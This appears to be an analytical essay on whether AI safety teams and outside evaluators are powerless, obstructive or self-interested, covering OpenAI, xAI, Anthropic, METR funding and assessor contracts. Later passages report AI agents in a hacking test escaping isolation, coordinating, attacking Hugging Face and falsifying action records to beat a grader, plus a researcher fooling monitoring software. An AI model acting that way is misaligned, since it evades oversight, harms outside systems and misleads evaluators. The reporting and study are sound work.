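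The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate the Challenger disaster, called one chapter of its report "The Silent Safety Program". It found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the pre-launch discussion with Thiokol, the booster contractor. NASA had cut its safety staff over the years. At the centre that managed the boosters, the remaining safety staff reported to the official in charge of the engineering they checked. The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator.

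The space shuttle Columbia was destroyed on its return to Earth because insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. While it was in orbit, engineers studying the impact asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the relevant meetings but stayed passive, and that they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The board recommended that an independent authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, control technical requirements and decide on every exception to them.

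Ball was therefore right that managers ignored good warnings, but wrong about who gave them. NASA's safety department was close to the powerless one Musk described. The investigators thought its staff were too weak and too dependent on the programme they checked. They recommended giving the staff more power and independence, which is almost the opposite of what OpenAI did in 2024.

Ball's other two examples support different conclusions. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, executives had flown out partly to praise its crew for seven years without a serious injury. That record was little evidence of the state of the well, which supports Ball's warning about counting the wrong things. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, however, a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the plant's operator and its regulators, and called for the regulators to be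 more independent.

In a reply to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Musk said that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a safety team, yet Tesla makes the safest car and NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule most to carry astronauts. Mowshowitz answered in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Tesla has an environmental, health and safety team and that SpaceX has teams for flight safety and mission assurance. NASA also certified Dragon before regular crewed flights began, and it has safety officials who report separately from its programme managers.

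SpaceX's injury record gives another reason to doubt that safety is everyone's job there. In 2023, Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported injuries at the company, and some employees blamed a lax safety culture, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). SpaceX has defended its record and says it trains staff extensively. Workplace injuries also don't show that its rockets are dangerous.

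### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

In a comment on Ball's essay, a reader objected that Superalignment had been a research project and never a watchdog. Ball had already conceded part of this. Many safety staff at AI companies are researchers, and their work can end up in the product.

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. It began as an attempt to solve a safety problem. A system trained with rewards learns to do whatever earns them, but designers often can't write a formula for what they want. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried asking people to compare examples of a system's behavior instead.

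One of their tests used a simple simulated robot that had to learn a backflip. At first the robot moved at random. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip, and a program learned to predict those choices. The robot then practised movements that the program scored highly, and the person compared more clips. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of the person's time, the robot could do a backflip.

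OpenAI researchers next used comparisons to train language models to write better summaries. In early 2022 they applied the method to GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked. When someone told it to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might respond with a list of similar requests. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the answers that GPT-3 produced, and the researchers used these answers and rankings to train new versions, called InstructGPT.

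The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it in November 2022.

Ball himself called the method the key innovation that made ChatGPT useful to ordinary consumers. The people who developed it are hard to describe as either there for show or obstructive. Some people who fear human extinction from AI even complain that the method helped the industry move faster. But companies adopted it because it made their product better, so its success does not show what they do when a safety researcher recommends something that would lose them money.

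### Superalignment's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team wanted to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team could do little without computing power, because such research requires running and retraining large models.

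That December the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. Since no superhuman AI existed, the researchers used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to stand in for the human supervisor. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on the weaker model's labels, which contained many mistakes, and GPT-4 often did better than the weaker model. When the training also encouraged GPT-4 to favour its own confident answers over those labels, it did nearly as well on language tasks as GPT-3.5, a model between the two in capability. A team that existed only for show would not have needed to run this experiment, though it left the main problem unsolved.

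In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the 20% of computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

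Ball took Leike's resignation posts as a sign of how officious the head of a safety team can become. Leike had written that OpenAI must become a "safety-first" company, and Ball invited readers to imagine what Leike had been like when he had power. But if Fortune's report is right, Leike lacked the power to get the chips OpenAI had publicly promised him.

Some of the researchers continued their work in other groups at OpenAI, but later safety teams there also lost staff or closed. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work, left in August 2024 for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people there had once worked on the safety of very advanced AI and only about 16 remained. In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared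 for such systems. A small Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024, lasted until February 2026.

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, survived several changes of leadership. The company kept this team, whose work is closest to checking a product before release, while closing groups with broader aims. This record does not fit well with the image of a bureaucracy that nobody can close. OpenAI's executives closed or reorganised its safety teams more easily than many employers could close a diversity office, because no law required the teams and no court gave the company credit for having them.

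### Counting the safety staff

AI companies don't publish how many people work on safety. Olson asked them for figures for her March 2026 column, which also ran in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, and they declined. At her request, Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of the companies' more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them.

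Glass.ai's method could have counted too many people or too few. It included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. But it would have missed staff whose public profiles did not mention safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but again refused to give their own figures. xAI did not reply.

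Anthropic told Olson that it embedded safety across its main teams, "not siloed into one function". Ball would probably approve, but the arrangement makes a safety headcount hard to interpret, because a company that spreads the work well may look much like one that neglects it. Musk's claim that safety is everyone's job raises the same difficulty. To tell such companies apart, an outsider would have to ask who runs a particular test and who can delay a release if the model fails it.

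Counting published research avoids the problem of job titles but has similar limits. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used this method, and its author warned that even an accurate count may not reflect what people want to know. A company could publish many papers on alignment and ignore them all when it releases a model.

### Working at xAI

xAI comes closest to a test of having almost no safety department. Its AI safety team, which worked to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons, had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to former employees interviewed by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

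X's safety staff, who were separate from xAI's team, repeatedly warned managers that Grok's image tools might let users make illegal sexual pictures of children or celebrities. They had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact. This is a practical weakness of making safety everyone's job, because a warning needs to reach somebody who has to act on it.

In early December, three senior employees responsible for safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving xAI. KEYT named Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, among those who left. The same month, xAI added its image-editing tools to X, where anyone with an account could use them. Users had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs since the spring, but the change let such images spread much faster and more widely. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that over 11 days Grok produced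 about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He said any exceptions would come from users tricking the system, and that xAI fixes such faults immediately. X later blocked some edits of images of real people in places where such edits were illegal. Regulators in California, Britain and the European Union opened investigations. Meanwhile, daily downloads of Grok rose by 72%, so the company had a commercial reason to be slow to listen to its safety staff.

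More people left xAI in February 2026, including Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who had led research and safety, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). Former employees told The Verge, a technology site, that the safety team was gone. One called safety "a dead org at xAI". Another said that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", that engineers sent their changes straight to the public product, and that Musk saw safety as a form of censorship.

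Both sources were anonymous, and "zero safety" was an exaggeration, since one of them said that basic filters for child abuse images remained. Musk responded publicly with his post about the "fake department". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported that he also said some departures came from a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". He did not address the claim that engineers skipped review or say who at xAI did the safety work that he called everyone's job.

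xAI's recruiting suggests that it did see a need for specialists. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that xAI tried to hire more people for its AI safety team after the scandal over the images. An undated xAI advertisement, *Manager, Safety Operations*, sought a manager in Texas for shift work that might involve violent threats and pornography. That sounds like trust and safety work, and would do little to show whether Grok could help someone make a biological weapon.

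Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has said that he raised that danger. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX, which now owns it, claiming that Ba had fired him the previous September just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. Claims Journal reported that the companies did not immediately comment. According to *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026), Kim told a New York City Council hearing in October that his boss had called AI safety useless because AI would "kill us all anyway". A SpaceX representative told the hearing that she did not know about his dismissal.

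Kim's claims are unproven, and he now runs the Center for AI Safety, which has a professional interest in the subject. His account is also more favorable to Musk than that of The Verge's sources. Kim alleges in his lawsuit that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba ignored Musk's instructions, whereas one of the anonymous sources said that Musk himself wanted the model "more unhinged". But Kim and the sources all describe safety staff who could not get the company to listen.

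The evidence at xAI supports the complaint that safety departments are powerless rather than the complaint that they obstruct. The main sign of obstruction is the restrictions that annoyed Musk, but the images Grok produced soon afterwards make it hard to argue that its safeguards were too strict.

### Teams that did slow something down

Google is a better example for the complaint about obstruction. Someone there had enough influence to change how Gemini drew people, and the change made it worse for users. But the public record does not establish that a safety department was responsible.

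OpenAI has delayed models over safety, with mixed results. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model in November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A critic can fairly say that OpenAI delayed the model for nine months over a danger that did not appear, although the company could not have known this in advance.

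The delay before GPT-4 is harder to criticise because the work that held back the release also improved the product. OpenAI spent six months making the model safer and more reliable before releasing it in March 2023. By the company's own measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to forbidden requests and 40% more likely to give factual answers.

By May 2024, OpenAI's launch schedule was putting pressure on safety testing. The Washington Post reported that staff had about a week to test GPT-4o for dangerous abilities, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the schedule was stressful for the team. This report and the Superalignment team's lack of chips support the complaint that safety staff at OpenAI were powerless in 2024. The company halted some releases and training runs in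 2026, which suggests that safety findings later had more influence.

The complaints that safety departments are for show or obstruct don't fit Anthropic well. Its researchers developed screens against requests about chemical weapons that worked well in testing and caused users little inconvenience. But Mrinank Sharma, who led the company's safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, the same month Anthropic loosened its safety policy. In a letter quoted by Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, he wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to let principles govern what an organisation does. His departure is a reason to doubt that even a well-staffed safety team decides what its company does.

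## The claim that funders, evaluators and staff need the alarm to continue

A safety researcher who loses an argument inside a company can move to an outside group, as Kim did when he went from xAI to the Center for AI Safety. Critics think these groups have a different fault, because donors pay them to study a danger and they could lose income and influence if people stopped believing in it.

In its full form, the critics' argument is that funding and alarm reinforce each other. Donors who fear a catastrophe fund people who study catastrophes, and those people choose what to test, decide which results count as dangerous, and often advise the donors on what to fund next. An alarming result brings press coverage, invitations from legislators and more grants. A reassuring one tends to prompt a request for a harder test, since nobody can prove that next year's model will be harmless. Researchers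 who concluded that the problem was small would be weakening the case for funding their own jobs.

This can happen even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten groups begin with different opinions about how dangerous AI is, and donors renew only the grants of the five most worried. Those five will be more alarmed on average than the original ten, even if nobody has changed their mind. Donors also depend on the people they pay to tell them what the work is worth, as the legislature does in Niskanen's model.

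Outside the field, AI companies and their investors have a reason to declare the problem solved, because they gain when customers and governments think the models are safe. They also have far more money than the people who warn about the risks. The argument therefore doesn't explain the whole public debate well. It is stronger against evaluators, because governments and journalists treat their measurements as neutral.

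### Sacks's charges

Sacks made this argument about a company before he made it about charities. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay describing AI as something people grow more than make, and do not fully understand. Sacks accused him on X of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this theory, Anthropic frightens legislators into passing rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't.

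In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides had a real disagreement about the technology. He also cited Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called its mission hypocritical because the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem while building the thing it warns about. Sincerity is only a partial answer to Sacks, because a company can profit from a fear that its founders really have.

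The effects of Anthropic's warnings are better evidence of its motives than its founders' characters are. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which spares small developers most of its duties and so would do little to hold back start-ups. Alarm can also hurt the company that raises it. In June 2026 the federal government blocked the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cyber risks. Hashim noted this in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, when OpenAI's next model met the same obstacle. Anthropic might still gain from heavier rules in future, but a firm that wanted only to burden its competitors would not have chosen this outcome.

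In November 2025, Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex" of donors and nonprofits, relying on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict AI regulation or a halt to advanced systems. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors linked to effective altruism, including Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. She put their combined spending on existential risk from AI at more than $1 billion.

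Sacks thought this money explained why 39% of Americans in a poll saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 83% of Chinese respondents. The comparison cannot show this, because the two countries also differ in their press, politics and recent economic growth, and the poll did not ask people where they got their opinions. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the subjects these donors pay for. If he is right, the donations have had little influence on what most people worry about.

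The concentration of funding among a few donors is harder to dismiss. Roytburg reported that the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map use similar language without necessarily coordinating. Groups that depend on the same few donors can learn what those donors like without coordinating.

### Where the money comes from

Moskovitz's organisation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), remains the most important funder, and some of its recipients depend on it heavily. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists its grants in *Support us*. Coefficient Giving gave it $22.7 million in October 2026, about 50 times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor in the field, gave it that month. Coefficient's listed grants to Epoch since June 2022 total about $47.8 million.

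Other groups have grown quickly too. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million for METR out of a $38 million grant for work with RAND, a research organisation. In August 2026 METR said it had raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026). Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes the sum as new commitments and doubles it to get a yearly rate of $142 million. That probably overstates METR's income, because donors often spread a commitment over several years and METR may not keep raising money at that rate.

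Much larger sums may follow. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan also wrote that Coefficient Giving's next $40 billion a year depends on two AI companies going public. The $40 billion figure is best read as a hope, since it is about four times the $10.1 billion in total assets that Protos found in the latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the Moskovitz foundation that works with Coefficient.

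Staff at the AI companies will also become rich if the share sales go ahead, and many of them care about safety. Leicht says the prospect of this new money gives a handful of advocacy groups reason to protect their position. He expects donors to find few organisations in Washington with experienced political staff, and to overfund those few or give nothing. The groups that already have money can then build the contacts and track records that attract more of it.

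Leicht cites the response to a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan as an example of what a narrow field can do. They published the draft, which was nearly 300 pages long, before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would have turned the strongest state laws on frontier AI into federal law and increased funding for the government's AI testing centre. In return, it would have overridden many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan without mentioning the draft's safety provisions.

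A hostile reader could take this as proof that the groups would rather have the problem than a solution. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, has a more ordinary explanation. The groups thought they would get a better bill by waiting, and they had allies, including labour unions and child safety campaigners, who would never have accepted the trade. He doesn't blame them for that bet. He objects that no other safety group had the money to make a different one, and he proposes funding more groups with different politics.

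### People who could earn more elsewhere

The usual reply to the charge of self-interest is that many of these people could earn more by building models. The pay gap is real. Hashim put the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics between $80,000 and $124,000, and reported that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times that. METR's trouble hiring also suggests that alarm is not an easy way to make a career. It has the money to hire but too few applicants of the kind it wants. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was struggling to find researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

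This reply works for a machine learning researcher at a nonprofit, who probably has an offer from a laboratory, but not for safety staff at Anthropic or OpenAI, who already have a laboratory's salary and shares, or for a campaigner who could not build a model. Money is also not the only reward. An academic who warns about AI may testify to a legislature or advise a minister, which few academics do.

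The critics rarely mention that the pay gap also gives evaluators a reason to avoid annoying the AI companies they hope to work for. Hashim compared the movement of outside experts into the companies to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they oversee, which can change a person's incentives too subtly for anyone to notice.

Some employees have been willing to give up money to speak freely. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed this would cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition, and he kept the shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested.

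These cases are strong evidence that the two men meant what they said, but weaker evidence about institutions. The most worried employees are the most likely to resign, so resignations don't show what the average researcher thinks. A person who gives up shares may also later run a nonprofit whose budget depends on the same warning, as Kokotajlo did when he founded a forecasting group. Someone in that position may be as sincere as before and still find it harder to say publicly that he was wrong.

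Defenders also say that companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, but the companies seem to tolerate talk of a general danger more easily than detailed complaints about their own conduct. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement on the risk of extinction in 2023. But OpenAI's exit agreements restricted criticism of the company, and in June 2024 a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. This pattern counts against the theory that employees profit from alarm, because the complaints most useful to the public are the ones most likely to get an employee fired.

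### The dispute over METR

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. On 12 September, in his essay on slowing AI development, Amodei made a much broader proposal that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. He named METR as an example, compared the idea to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it at once. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

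The New York Post then reported on METR's connections to Anthropic. According to the summary in The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had once shared a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. The Post also noted that Barnes had been close to effective altruism at university and that several METR staff came from Oxford.

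On 14 September the newsletter writer Kevin Bass published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. Bass (2026) alleged that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, that they had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that this wealth supported METR. He said the same money paid for the Tarbell Center, which funds journalism about AI. He concluded that Anthropic's network was selling both the problem and the solution, and that as Anthropic grew it would pay for more alarm, which would create more demand for evaluators. He asked Congress to investigate. The post drew nearly 5 million views, according to Protos, which did not verify his claims but compared several of them with public records.

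Some of what Bass alleged is true. Moskovitz has said that his Anthropic shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Coefficient Giving's records list $3.7 million in grants to Tarbell, which says that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025 and that donors don't control its reporting. But the $7.7 billion figure is an upper limit, and the real stake could be much smaller. Protos reported a Forbes estimate that the donated stake was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion.

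The link from those shares to METR is the weakest part of the case, although everything Bass says about METR depends on it. Anthropic does not pay METR, though Bass wrote that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". METR's listed supporters include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small amount from a contract with the European Union's AI office. Its list of supporters, which is incomplete, does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving.

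Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, traced $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspected that Coefficient had expected the money to reach METR, but conceded that he could not prove it. If the $10 million was part of the $71 million, it was about a seventh of the total. Losing that much would hurt METR but not close it, so it doesn't follow that METR cannot survive unless Anthropic prospers.

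Bass overlooked a connection that is at least as direct. METR also receives money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

The personal ties are better documented than the financial ones, partly because METR disclosed some of them. In a passage Gyges quotes, METR wrote that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister. An accountant with such ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit. Where someone went to university, by contrast, is very weak evidence of whether their measurements are accurate.

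A week later, Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described some AI safety experts as "regulatory migrants" from work against disinformation. Its summary gives one example, a researcher who had been a fellow at the German Marshall Fund and had once called for special restrictions on Trump's posts. Andreessen offered less evidence when he made a similar claim, but one example does not establish a wider pattern. The article also criticizes METR's chief executive for having supported open borders, which has no obvious bearing on whether a model can escape from a test environment.

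### METR's answers

METR's main defence is its funding rules. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule seems to have become stricter, since an older post by Barnes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* described a limit that excluded only senior decision-makers and kept such donations below half of METR's funding. The present rule also prevents METR from benefiting from the surge in employee donations that Leicht expects, unless the money arrives through an intermediary.

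The rules make a large exception for free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. METR accepts them because it can't test a model without running it. Gyges objects that the tokens are worth millions of dollars, though he is sure METR would never resell them. A company could end much of METR's research by no longer supplying tokens, which gives the companies some power over METR but doesn't give METR a reason to exaggerate danger.

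Bass's theory depends on METR frightening the public about AI in general. Gyges instead thinks METR is too friendly with Anthropic and too weak to restrain it, since METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can ask METR's staff to leave. A biased evaluator could in principle do both, by describing AI as terrifying and Anthropic as the safest firm that makes it. A critic could check for this bias by comparing how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats Anthropic's rivals.

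METR's published findings do not fit either suspicion neatly. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. But it found that the agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

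In one part of this work, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model would, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. METR published the result. It added that the monitors would have caught him almost at once if they had also been reading his notes, so a current model would find the same trick very difficult.

In an earlier experiment, METR gave experienced programmers AI tools and found that the programmers overestimated how much the tools helped. An organisation that only wanted to make AI look powerful would have had little reason to run or publish that study. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it warned that its result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, instead of just announcing the highest number.

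A critic can reasonably answer that METR's reassurance was temporary, since the risk report also predicted that sturdier rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months. Predictions of that kind can keep an evaluator in work indefinitely. But events tested this one quickly. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which had no grant that depended on AI looking dangerous, disclosed the attack before OpenAI or METR had said anything.

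### OpenAI chooses its assessors

OpenAI acted on Altman's promise on 16 November 2026 by signing agreements with four organisations. It said the work would also meet the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz collected the terms, and the table gives the subject and main limits of each assessment.

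| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | A team of six for four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment still needs agreement |
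| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get more access than outside testers usually do, including unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers, but much less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for such arrangements,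 that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessor's team. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the programme a retreat from Altman's promise. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI appears to have dismissed them for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, they may make current employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

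Apollo's terms on publication are the most detailed. It will write two reports that describe its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its case. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms are better than those for METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the whole post. METR (2026) disclosed that requirement at the top of the post.

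The assessors differ on who should pay. OpenAI describes its general approach in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). According to a summary by the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties the payment to the result. METR's rules forbid it to take the money. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair compensation, as they do in older industries. Goodfire has the closest commercial relationship. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

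OpenAI chooses the assessors, limits what they can see, and will decide whether to invite them back. None of these terms rewards an assessor for raising the alarm, and one that wants a second contract has a reason to soften its criticism.

### The opposite pressure on auditors

Financial auditors have worked under the same pressure for much longer. A company's shareholders need an honest opinion of its accounts, but the company pays for the audit, and an auditor that is too strict may lose the client. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that concealed enormous debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001.

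Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars auditors of public companies from selling those clients most kinds of consulting and makes the partner in charge of an audit hand it over after five years. The Act also has independent directors, rather than executives, choose the auditor, and it created a public board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their own auditors. No law gives OpenAI's assessors equivalent protections.

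An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much the way auditors are paid can matter. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories reduced pollution. The auditors came from the same profession as before, so their characters probably hadn't changed much.

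In a similar system for AI, companies could pay into a common fund that they do not control, and a public body could assign evaluators at random and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. The repeated tests would catch an evaluator who exaggerated a danger as readily as one who hid it, which would answer the objections of both Bass and Gyges. The difficulty would be finding enough qualified firms to assign. In November 2026, OpenAI's four assessors included METR, which could not find enough researchers for the work it already had.

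## How safety researchers answer the comparison as a whole

Safety researchers' most general answer to the DEI comparison is that other people can check their claims, much as the inspectors in Gujarat could catch a false report because a second person could measure the same chimney again. The researchers make claims about what machines do, for example that a model will cheat when it can't finish a task honestly, or that it can break into other computers. Anyone with access to the model can test it. If the model doesn't do what they claim, the claim is wrong, whatever the tester's politics and whoever paid for the test.

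This only partly separates safety from diversity work, since Kalev and colleagues tested diversity programmes against employers' records and found that some did little. The bigger difference is that a developer can run a model thousands of times and change one condition, whereas nobody can run an employer with and without a diversity officer and hold everything else fixed. OpenAI did this with its models after one of its tests went badly wrong in July 2026. It found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That result is equally useful to people who fear the danger and people who think it exaggerated.

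Tests can also embarrass the people who gave a warning, as when OpenAI held back GPT-2 over misuse that did not appear.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The test that went wrong was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each exercise gives an agent (a model that can operate a computer by itself) software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn the most its models could do, so it had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. But the agents shared Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI let them use to install programs.

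Many of the exercises were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw, and 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident.

On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible exercise discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory whose names other agents could read. It asked for help in a folder's name. Three hours later 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents eventually took part.

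Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify the records of their own actions, and find out how the grading worked.

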